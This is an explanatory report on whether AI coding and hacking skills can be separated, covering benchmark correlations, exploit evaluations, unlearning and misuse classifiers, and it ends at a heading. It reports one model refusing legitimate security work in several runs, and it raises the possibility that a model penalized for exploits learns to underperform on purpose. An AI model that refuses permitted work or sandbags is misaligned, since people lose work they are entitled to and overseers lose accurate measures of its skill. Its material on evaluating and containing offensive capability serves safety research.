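The simplest way to test this is to compute the correlation between coding and hacking scores across models. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

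Coding and hacking scores would almost certainly correlate strongly across AI models, but that would be very little evidence about whether the two skills are separable. A typical model from 2026 is better than one from 2023 at programming, hacking, chemistry and translation, so scores on almost any two of these will correlate. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because older children are taller and know more words.

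A partial correlation corrects for this. It measures how closely two scores are related after subtracting what a third score predicts about each of them. If C is a model's coding score, H its hacking score and G a measure of its general ability, the formula is:

$$r_{CH \cdot G} = \frac{r_{CH} - r_{CG}\, r_{HG}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{CG}^2)(1 - r_{HG}^2)}}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that all three pairwise correlations are 0.9. The numerator is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 and the denominator is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the partial correlation is about 0.47. Holding general ability fixed therefore reduces a very strong correlation to a moderate one. If coding and hacking had correlated at 0.81 instead of 0.9, the partial correlation would have been zero.

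Even 0.47 may be too high, because a general ability score is only an estimate, and controlling for it doesn't remove the effect of whatever general ability it misses. Suppose all three tests measure only general ability, each with some random error. Their pairwise correlations could all be 0.9, and the partial correlation between coding and hacking would still be 0.47, even though the two skills had no special connection. An index built from many tests would have less error. In this example, a perfect index would correlate with both coding and hacking at about 0.95, and the partial correlation would fall to zero.

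Holding a general index fixed can also correct too much. These indexes usually include coding benchmarks, so controlling for them removes some of the programming skill that the test is meant to examine. The choice of coding benchmark matters too. According to *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), any single benchmark is at best a noisy and partial measure of coding ability, especially if developers have optimized their models for it.

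Finally, 19 models may be too few for a precise estimate. With that many, a measured partial correlation of 0.47 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.77. The real uncertainty is larger because successive models from one company are similar, so they aren't independent cases.

### What published analyses cover

Nobody seems to have published this calculation for coding and hacking, but several researchers have looked for a common factor in scores on more ordinary benchmarks.

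Studies that compare AI models across several tests generally find that a single factor explains much of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyzes 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and finds that one factor accounts for 90 percent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, puts the share at 75 percent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies, in which the average correlations between tests were 0.56 and 0.73. A high raw correlation between coding and hacking scores would therefore be unsurprising.

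There are some signs that coding ability can vary independently of other abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. However, the paper includes correlations between tests with as few as five models in common, so this one could easily be a fluke.

Better evidence comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind Epoch AI's general capabilities index. The method gives each model a single ability number that predicts most benchmark scores well. But the paper also cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second pattern, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, called "Claudiness" because it is common in Claude models. Someone could check whether models with this pattern also hack better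 than their general ability predicts. If they do, programming and hacking probably share something beyond general ability.

### How fast the two abilities have grown

Another approach is to compare rates of progress in coding and hacking. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that it can complete at a given success rate. METR, a research nonprofit, developed this measure for software engineering, and others have since applied it to hacking.

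Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used five security benchmarks to estimate AI models' horizon, the length of task they can solve half the time. The horizon for hacking tasks was six minutes for the best models and was doubling about every five months, compared with about seven in METR's study of software tasks. A later Lyptus Research study with ten professional security experts found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, gives the best models' horizon in that study as 3.2 hours.

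The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its own estimate in February 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares that estimate with METR's software results over roughly the same period.

| Study | Tasks | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Peters | Hacking | Five years to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
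| AISI | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| METR, as calculated by AISI | Software | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

The AISI and METR doubling times are close. Leaving any one model out of AISI's data gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes METR's 4.2. So these figures are not good evidence that hacking ability has been growing faster or slower than programming ability.

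Similar growth rates don't show that one ability predicts the other, because two unrelated abilities can double at the same pace if models improve at everything. A better test is whether a model that is above the trend for hacking is also above the trend for software engineering.

Claude Mythos Preview was above the trend in both hacking and software. AISI reports that it and GPT‑5.5 substantially exceeded the hacking trend, and adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortens the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.0. Mythos Preview may have been further ahead in hacking than in software, but AISI's test was too easy to measure this well. Only six of the test's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process.

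The absolute horizons are harder to compare than the growth rates. Peters found much shorter horizons for hacking than METR had found for software. Many of his human times came directly or indirectly from Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems where the recorded time is the fastest team's. A task that took that team ten minutes might take an ordinary professional an hour. Peters agreed with a commenter that this could explain much of the gap, so the shorter horizons don't necessarily mean that models were worse at hacking.

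Products sold for programming can now do a good deal of hacking. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which both novices and people with technical backgrounds struggled with the harder capture-the-flag challenges, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND now finds that people without security expertise can solve all of them with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. But the underlying models had also improved since August, and an assistant that runs commands itself is more useful than a chatbot that only suggests them. The result therefore shows that one product can have both abilities, but not that better programming caused the better hacking.

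### Epoch AI's index of hacking ability

In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one score, the Cyber-ECI. It adapts the method of the general index, which can place models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

| Type of benchmark | Examples | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Cybench, InterCode-CTF, and AISI's and OpenAI's own sets | Break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden text |
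| Cyber ranges | AISI's, OpenAI's and the security company Irregular's | Carry out a whole attack on a simulated network |
| Flaws in real software | CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CVE-Bench | Cause a crash, or go on to gain access or control |
| Flaws in smart contracts | Anthropic's SCONE-Bench | Find and exploit errors in programs that hold cryptocurrency |
| Command-line work | NL2Bash | Turn a plain-language instruction into a command |
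| Defense | Microsoft's CTI-REALM | Write rules that detect an attack from a report about it |

Epoch AI describes most of the Cyber-ECI benchmarks as tests of exploit development, and only CTI-REALM is explicitly about defense. NL2Bash could equally well appear in a coding index, so a small part of any correlation between coding and Cyber-ECI scores would come from similar tasks in both.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months. GPT‑5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Much of its lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-Bench and AISI's ranges, where scores could still rise after they had topped out on older tests such as Cybench.

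Some of the early disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because people tested different versions of it. An early version scored close to GPT‑5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was considerably stronger. The early version achieved Mythos Preview's three successes in the simulated corporate attack but never finished a second range, Cooling Tower, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In AISI's later tests, the newer version completed the corporate attack six times out of ten and Cooling Tower three times. GPT‑5.5 completed the corporate attack three times.

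Comparing two versions of one model is an unusually good test of separability, since they should differ much less than models released a year apart. If the later version were much better at hacking but barely better at programming, that would be decent evidence that the two skills are separable. Checking this would require coding scores for both versions.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists several of Mythos Preview's other scores at launch, which make its lead at hacking easier to interpret.

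| Benchmark | What it tests | Mythos Preview | Next best |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Programming tasks with many steps | 82% | 75.1% (GPT‑5.4) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 94.5% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| HLE, with tools | Expert questions in many fields | 64.7% | 53.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| GraphWalks | Searching very long texts | 80% | 38.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

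The jump in hacking doesn't look isolated. The model also led in programming, and its largest lead in the table was at searching long texts, which probably helps with reading large programs. Its tiny lead in science is weak evidence, because both models were near the maximum score.

However, we can't convert a seven-point lead on Terminal-Bench into months, so we can't compare it with seven months on the Cyber-ECI. The table also leaves out GPT‑5.5. A fair comparison would measure how many months ahead of trend Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 are on the general index and on a coding index. If Mythos Preview were seven months ahead on both, the hacking result would need no special explanation.

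Comparisons of later models have the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports gains in coding over Opus 5, and hacking results at least as good as those of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every test it includes. It also reports gains in mathematics, science and office work, so the coding and hacking results could reflect general improvement rather than a specific link between the two skills.

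### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The Cyber-ECI gives each model a single hacking score, so it can't show whether hacking is more than one skill. Opus 4.6's uneven record suggests that hacking involves several.

Epoch AI assessed exploit development and vulnerability discovery separately for Mythos Preview. It found a clear jump in exploit development, which Anthropic's own tests on known Firefox crashes also support. It couldn't tell how much vulnerability discovery had improved. No public benchmark of finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models, and ExploitBench doesn't test the ability to find new flaws, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

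Published reports of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities across 21 notable organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. By June, according to a later count by Epoch AI, the monthly number of such reports was more than 3.5 times the record from before the Mythos announcement.

But companies were also searching much harder for flaws. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI had started a similar program called Daybreak. A company that spends ten times as much on the same model should expect to find more flaws. Measuring the model's contribution would require running an older and a newer model on the same code with the same budget.

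Curl, a widely used library for transferring data, comes closer to a test of what Mythos Preview could add, because its maintainers had already checked the code very thoroughly, reportedly with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers from this that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. Curl may also have had few flaws left to find, in which case even a far better model would have found little.

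Pancake, the maintainer of the reverse-engineering program radare2, had a different experience. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake describes getting 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner in October and spotting no false positives. Pancake had already fixed all the bugs found through early access to OpenAI's Daybreak. Radare2 has more than a million lines of code and one main maintainer, so it probably had more flaws left than curl. The scanner also built the program, ran it and checked each finding, and pancake gives that setup much of the credit.

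AISLE, a security startup, went further than the curl maintainer. *AI agents vs code vulnerabilities* recounts that on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE argued that smaller and cheaper models already had much of what looked special about it. AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased.

Recognizing a flaw is much easier than finding it. The human code reviewers, for example, missed a vulnerability until someone warned them about it. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, describes a benchmark designed around this difference. It uses nine flaws that Mythos found, all of which several models could identify when told where to look and what to look for. The benchmark tests whether a model can find and describe them without that help.

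Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* partly supports AISLE's argument. In its tests, GPT‑5.4 and Opus 4.6 both found the FreeBSD flaw and flaws in Botan, a cryptography library. Only Opus 4.6 found one in the operating system OpenBSD, and neither model fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg or in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. Older models could evidently find some of the showcase flaws, but the search is easier for a company that already knows where the flaws are.

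Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery may come mostly from how it evaluates suspected flaws. Epoch AI thinks it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better than earlier models, partly because it can test whether a flaw is real by trying to write an exploit. But its severity ratings are still often wrong. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* discusses 27 findings, and the model rated 14 of them incorrectly, nearly always too high.

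Anthropic has since published a direct measure of discovery, the CVE Rediscovery benchmark, though all 1,829 vulnerabilities it covers had already been published. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards turned off, found 81.3 percent. The difference of about 150 vulnerabilities is too large to be luck. With the safeguards on, a low score might only mean that a filter had blocked the work.

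This benchmark's main weakness is that a model may have read about the vulnerabilities during training. Anthropic itself warned in April that such tests make it hard to distinguish new ability from memory. The comparison also covers only two models, so it can't show whether coding scores predict vulnerability discovery.

Mozilla's results are harder to attribute to memory because the flaws were new. One of its engineers told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery results on Firefox, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But the two versions ran in separate scanning campaigns, and the engineer didn't say whether Mozilla spent the same amount on both.

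By December 2026, models could both find and exploit flaws in a single test. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that GPT‑6 and GPT‑6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's most difficult cyber range. Its designers hadn't planted a flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), so the models had to find one before they could exploit it. Any gap between finding and exploiting flaws in early 2026 seems to have narrowed a good deal for the best models.

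The correlation between coding and hacking scores could be quite different for models released in early 2026 than for those released at the end of the year. In early 2026, a model's programming ability might have been a fair guide to how well it found flaws but a poor guide to whether it could exploit them.

### Coding models that choose insecure code

Some results count against the idea that programming and security are a single skill. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of code samples, each showing a function from a real program before and after someone fixed a vulnerability in it. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the secure version, so guessing gives about 0.5. Each model saw 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java.

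The researchers just asked the model which version it preferred in one prompt, and asked it for the more secure version in the other. The table shows some of the results for C and C++.

| Model | No mention of security | Asked for the more secure version |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5 | 0.878 | 0.880 |
| GPT‑5.4 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.864 | 0.884 |
| Codestral 2508 (coding model) | 0.680 | 0.608 |
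| Qwen3 Coder Next (coding model) | 0.644 | 0.678 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.480 | 0.548 |

The two models sold specifically for coding both ranked in the bottom four in each language when the prompt didn't mention security. One of them, Mistral's Codestral, was also the only model that did worse when asked for the secure version. Damie and colleagues suggest that the developers of coding models may focus more on whether code works than on whether it is safe.

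However, the general models at the top are also excellent programmers, and they are probably much more capable overall than the two coding models. The specialists may therefore look bad at security because of the common factor again, simply because they are weaker models. The fairest comparison in the study is between two models from the same company. Codestral, the coding model, scored 0.680 on choosing secure code, and Mistral Large, which is bigger and more general, scored 0.480. This suggests that the coding model was better at the task, but a single pair is limited evidence.

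Asking for security also helped the models less than it helped the human developers in the password studies. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.777 in C and C++ and from 0.740 to 0.770 in Java. The effect may have been smaller because a developer who isn't reminded about password storage can leave the protection out altogether, while the models were comparing two nearly identical functions, so the difference between them was a clue even without the request.

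TOSSS tests defensive judgment. A model could choose the safer function every time and still be unable to exploit the other one. The benchmark can therefore show that coding specialists aren't automatically good at security, but it doesn't measure how well they can hack.

The security company Endor Labs found a similar gap in a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5, when it asked the model to repair real vulnerabilities without breaking the programs they were in. Fable 5 scored 59.8 percent on whether the code still worked and 19.0 percent on whether it was secure. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is among the best at exploiting flaws, so great skill at attacking software apparently doesn't guarantee skill at repairing it. This is one company's own benchmark, though, and Fable's safeguards may have lowered the score by interrupting some repairs.

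## Whether exploit skill comes from general training and can be removed

Benchmark scores can show that a model is good at both programming and hacking, but not where those skills came from. If hacking ability comes from general training, models that program better will also hack better. If it comes mostly from security exercises, a developer can leave those out of training.

### The claim that nobody trained Mythos Preview to hack

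In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the company "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and credited general improvements for its ability to do so.

One test they published with this claim shows how suddenly the skill appeared. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data gets into a program, in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

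So the number of minor crashes roughly doubled, while cases of full control rose from zero to ten. The pattern was similar when the researchers gave the models flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

A jump like this doesn't require special training. An exploit usually needs many steps to go right in a row, so a modest improvement at each step can have a large effect on the result. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time will finish about 3 percent of its attempts (0.7¹⁰), while one that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish about 35 percent. But practice on exploits could also raise the success rate at each step, so the jump fits either explanation.

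### The exploit tests of May 2026

The next month, Anthropic published a larger set of results in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which compared Mythos Preview with other models on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench.

ExploitBench gives a model a vulnerable version of Chrome's V8 engine, the patch that fixes the flaw and up to 300 turns to build an exploit. A program checks the exploit against several random arrangements of memory, so a lucky guess doesn't count. Every model could trigger the flaws. Only models from Opus 4.6 onward made any progress inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of it. Mythos Preview ran its own code for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did this for any flaw in the standard setup.

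In ExploitGym, each model had two hours per flaw, with standard protections turned off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview succeeded by exploiting a different flaw.

The updated version of SCONE-bench has 12 smart contracts whose real exploits became known after every tested model's training cutoff, so the models can't have memorized them. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and stole a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. With so few contracts, the dollar totals depend heavily on one or two valuable ones.

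An ExploitBench result is also evidence against memorization. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview used a plan that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had discussed privately with another exploit developer. The two had dismissed the plan as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information about the technique. So the model probably worked it out itself, though it may well have learned the underlying methods from published exploits.

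### What the claim leaves open

A model that its developer "did not explicitly train" in security can still have had a lot of exposure to it through general training. Training data drawn from much of the public internet will include exploit write-ups, security patches and arguments about both. Programming exercises also teach a model to reproduce crashes and trace them to their causes, which is the first part of an exploit developer's job.

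Outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic did. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, after testing GPT‑5.5, also regarded the abilities first seen in Mythos Preview as a byproduct of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. This view has some support, because a second company's general model reached a similar level within weeks. However, both companies could have used security exercises in training, and tests of the finished models wouldn't show it.

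The public debate over Mythos Preview, including the assessments by curl's maintainer, AISLE and Epoch AI, has mostly been about how large the advance was rather than where it came from.

### A model that skipped security tasks

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is a better test. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that Anthropic "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. If exploit skill depended on training on such tasks, it should have fallen behind in these models as their programming improved.

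The table combines results from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all with safeguards off. OSS-Fuzz is a harder version of the crash-tier test, with about 830 entry points. The number of trials and the time limits on ExploitBench differed slightly between the two cards.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | – | 38.5% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80% |
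| OSS-Fuzz: targets fully controlled | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts ending in a full exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: average capabilities gained, out of 16 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 10.8 |

Opus 5 went from almost no full Firefox exploits to more than half, apparently without training on any security exercises. It also slightly exceeded Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, three and a half months after Anthropic called that model a watershed. This is the strongest evidence for the April claim. Evidently, a developer can't keep a model from learning to write exploits just by leaving security tasks out of its training.

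According to the system card, Opus 5's training data included text generated by other models. If one of those models was good at exploits, Opus 5 could also have learned part of its exploit skill from that text.

The comparison with Mythos 5 suggests the opposite. Opus 5 programs about as well as Mythos 5. It beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a set of difficult software tasks, and came within half a percent of the best CursorBench score of Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. The Frontier-Bench result may slightly favor Opus 5, because flagged requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8 and Fable 5's filter flags more of them. Opus 5 was also nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but it took full control of 4 OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

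Two models can therefore be about equally good at programming but differ a lot at exploit development. Mythos 5 may have had security training that Opus 5 lacked, though Anthropic didn't say so in its announcement. Mythos 5 may also be larger. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, and extra size could help more with long exploits than with ordinary programming.

The gap is mainly in exploit writing. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on its simulated networks and judged it similar to both Mythos models at attacking small companies with weak security. The model finished the simulated corporate attack in eight of ten tries. These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an intruder who understands how companies run their computers can get far into them without writing a difficult exploit.

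Mythos 5.1 was substantially ahead of Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in Anthropic's system card for that model, but Opus 5.5 had caught up by late September. Unless Anthropic had started giving Opus security exercises by then, leaving them out of its training delayed the skill by only a few months.

### What security training adds

Some people who build specialized security models think general training isn't enough. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, tested six general models against two they had built by further training an open model of 80 billion parameters on tens of thousands of examples of attack and defense. The Defense version looks for flaws cautiously, and the Attack version does penetration testing and writes exploits.

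In one test, the models had to decide which of 150 functions contained a vulnerability and what type it was. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Model | Flaws identified, out of 78 | False alarms, out of 72 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defense model | 66 | 7 |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 |
| GPT‑5.4 | 58 | 24 |

The Defense model had the fewest false alarms, which matters to a company that has to check each one by hand. But its developers had trained it to call code safe whenever it was unsure, and any model can avoid false alarms by raising fewer alarms. Opus 4.7 found five more flaws than the Defense model did. The Defense model beat only OpenAI's two models on both flaws found and false alarms, and it beat the stronger one, Codex, by just two flaws and four false alarms. The comparison leaves out the open model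 that both specialists were built on, so it can't show how much the security training added.

Written instructions produced a larger gain. Dahiya and colleagues built five web applications with 118 known flaws. According to the counts in their table, Anthropic's Claude Code found 17 when simply asked to test the applications and 36 with professional security tools. It found 83 when it also followed written procedures, such as logging in as two different users and comparing what each could see. The paper's abstract gives lower percentages for the runs without the procedures. The model already had the necessary skills but didn't apply them systematically without the procedures.

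That makes the skill harder to control through training, because a user can supply the procedures afterward. Dahiya and colleagues draw a different lesson, arguing that general models lack records of how security testers work, since published accounts usually describe the attack that succeeded and leave out the many that failed. Programming practice might fill some of that gap, because a model that learns to fix code also spends much of its time trying something, reading the error and trying again.

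### More skill or fewer refusals

A version of a model sold for security work may be better at hacking, or it may just refuse less. The Attack model seems mostly to refuse less. When Dahiya and colleagues used it to run their testing system, it found about as many flaws as general models did. Its main advantage was that it kept going, while GPT‑5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three of every five runs. Mythos Preview can check its own bug reports carefully and also write exploits, which counts against Dahiya and colleagues' claim that no single model can be optimized for both attack and defense. They argue that a cautious model will decline to write exploits, but this confuses caution about false alarms with reluctance to help.

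Claude Mythos 5 isn't a specialist in this sense either. It shares its underlying model with Fable 5, so comparing the two would measure the effect of the safeguards, not of security training.

The safeguards can affect scores more than differences in skill do. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8 percent of the flaws in CyberGym with safeguards off and 1.0 percent with them on. Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1 percent and 7.1 percent, respectively, so the more skilled model scored lower with safeguards on.

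This makes OpenAI's comparison hard to interpret. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber scored 81.9 percent on CyberGym, the best of four models, according to Positive Technologies' *OpenAI released a comparison of GPT‑5.5 model versions for cybersecurity tasks*. But OpenAI had trained the first version mainly to be more permissive, and a model's score on such a test rises when it stops refusing questions it could already answer. To measure the effect of security training, a developer would have to compare versions with and without it, with refusals turned off in both.

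### How a developer could take the skill out

Developers have three main ways to remove a skill, which apply at different stages of training.

**Filtering the training data** comes first, before the model is trained. The developer decides what knowledge to exclude and labels some example documents. A classifier then scores the rest of the data, and the developer deletes whatever scores too high and trains the model on what remains. Because the model is never trained on the deleted material, that material can't be recovered from it later.

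With hacking, it is hard to decide which training data to delete. A model trained without exploit write-ups still learns how memory works, how to use a debugger and what thousands of security patches changed. If the developer deletes that material too, the model loses much of what makes it a good programmer and probably writes less secure code. The developer may not discover a bad choice until the end of an expensive training run.

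**Unlearning** starts from a finished model. The developer collects some text to forget and some to retain, then adjusts the model until it handles the first kind badly and the second kind as before. A well-known method called RMU does this by changing the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading. It minimizes

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

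Here F is the text to forget, R is the text to retain, h(x) is the model's internal activity on a passage x, and h₀(x) is the original model's activity on the same passage. The first term pushes the activity on the text to forget toward a fixed random direction u, scaled by c, so that later parts of the model can't use it. The second term penalizes any change in activity on the retained text, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

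Whether the model can still program after unlearning depends on how much the data it is trained to forget (F) differs from the data it is trained to retain (R). A crash report can be useful to a maintainer and an exploit developer for the same reasons. Putting such reports in F makes the model worse at debugging, while putting them in R lets it keep much of what an exploit developer needs.

**Selective training** takes place while the model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The developer can leave out tasks that involve exploits, as Anthropic did with Opus 5. This did no obvious harm to the model's programming, but it still developed exploit skill. The developer could also penalize the model for succeeding at exploits, but the model may then learn to refuse such tasks, or to do them badly on purpose, while keeping the skill.

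### What unlearning research found

The best-known early attempt to remove this kind of knowledge from a model is *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, 1,987 of them on cybersecurity. It also introduces RMU, a method for removing such knowledge from a trained model. RMU lowered the score of Zephyr, a small open model, on the cybersecurity questions from 44 to 28 percent, where guessing would give 25. Zephyr's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58 to 57 percent.

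The result looked promising, but the test was modest. Zephyr knew little about the subject to begin with, and answering questions about exploits is much easier than writing exploits. The model also lost a good deal of harmless knowledge about computer security, which the general test didn't show. Nobody would have used Zephyr for the long programming jobs that models do in 2026, so the result is little evidence of whether a model that programs well would still do so after the same removal.

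*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) later showed also that a little further training could restore most of the knowledge, even when the new text had nothing to do with the dangerous subject. RMU had apparently made the knowledge hard to reach without erasing it. This matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent users from retraining it.

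Data filtering has held up better, at least in biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did poorly on questions about those threats, kept their unrelated abilities, and resisted extensive retraining on the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

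### The attempt with Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried something similar on a commercial model in spring 2026. In the announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic writes that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, but doesn't describe the method or say how much difference it made.

The scores are at least consistent with a small effect. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 scored 64.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, up from 53.4 percent for Opus 4.6. Its cyber scores, which the blogger thezvi summarizes from the system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, hardly changed.

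| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag challenges) | 96% | 96% |
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 74% | 73% |
| Firefox, partial exploit | 22.8% | 45.2% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% |

A large gain in programming with no gain on CyberGym would fit a successful reduction in offensive skill, but it might also mean that the programming improvement didn't carry over to security. Cybench can't settle the question, because a model that already scores 96 percent has little room to improve. The rate of partial Firefox exploits roughly doubled, which counts against a strong reduction. Anthropic later gave a lower figure of 35.2 percent for attempts that reached at least a partial exploit, but that is still well above the rate for Opus 4.6.

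Testing whether the effort worked would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without that effort, and Anthropic hasn't published such a comparison. The exploit scores also soon rose again. Opus 4.8 was only slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's general index of ability, at 155.5 against 154.1, but its rate of full Firefox exploits was 8.8 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for Opus 4.7.

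### Why biology may be easier to remove

Much of dangerous biology consists of facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as how a particular strain of a pathogen behaves or which step in a procedure tends to fail. People had to learn these facts in a laboratory. If the documents recording them are missing from the training data, the model can't run the experiments to rediscover them.

Exploit development also depends on facts, such as how a particular browser arranges its memory, and a model without them would presumably work more slowly. But it can recover many of them from the program itself. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview read the source code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check and used a debugger when it needed to. It learned within seconds whether it was wrong. A coding assistant has the same tools because programmers need them. This makes the main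 weakness O'Brien and colleagues found in filtering, that a model can use information it is given, much more serious for software.

Writing exploits takes the ability to form a guess and test it against a running program, which is also most of what makes a model good at debugging. A developer could remove every published exploit from the training data without removing this ability, and weakening it would make the model worse at programming.

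The contrast with biology is only partial. Predicting how a change to a protein will affect its function takes general scientific skill, which improved in Opus 5 along with everything else. Filtering out facts about pathogens wouldn't remove that skill. Some parts of hacking also look like removable knowledge. A model that had never read about how intruders avoid detection on a company's network might struggle to learn those methods by trial and error, since it would have few chances to fail unnoticed on a real network. Removing that knowledge would hardly affect programmers, but it would make the model less useful to defenders who have to recognize those methods.

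## How a cyber misuse classifier decides what to block

Leaving security exercises out of training did not stop Claude Opus 5 from learning to write exploits. Companies that sell such models therefore mostly leave the skill in place and try to control what people use it for. One of their main tools is a classifier that checks each exchange and blocks any that look like part of an attack.

### The path of a request

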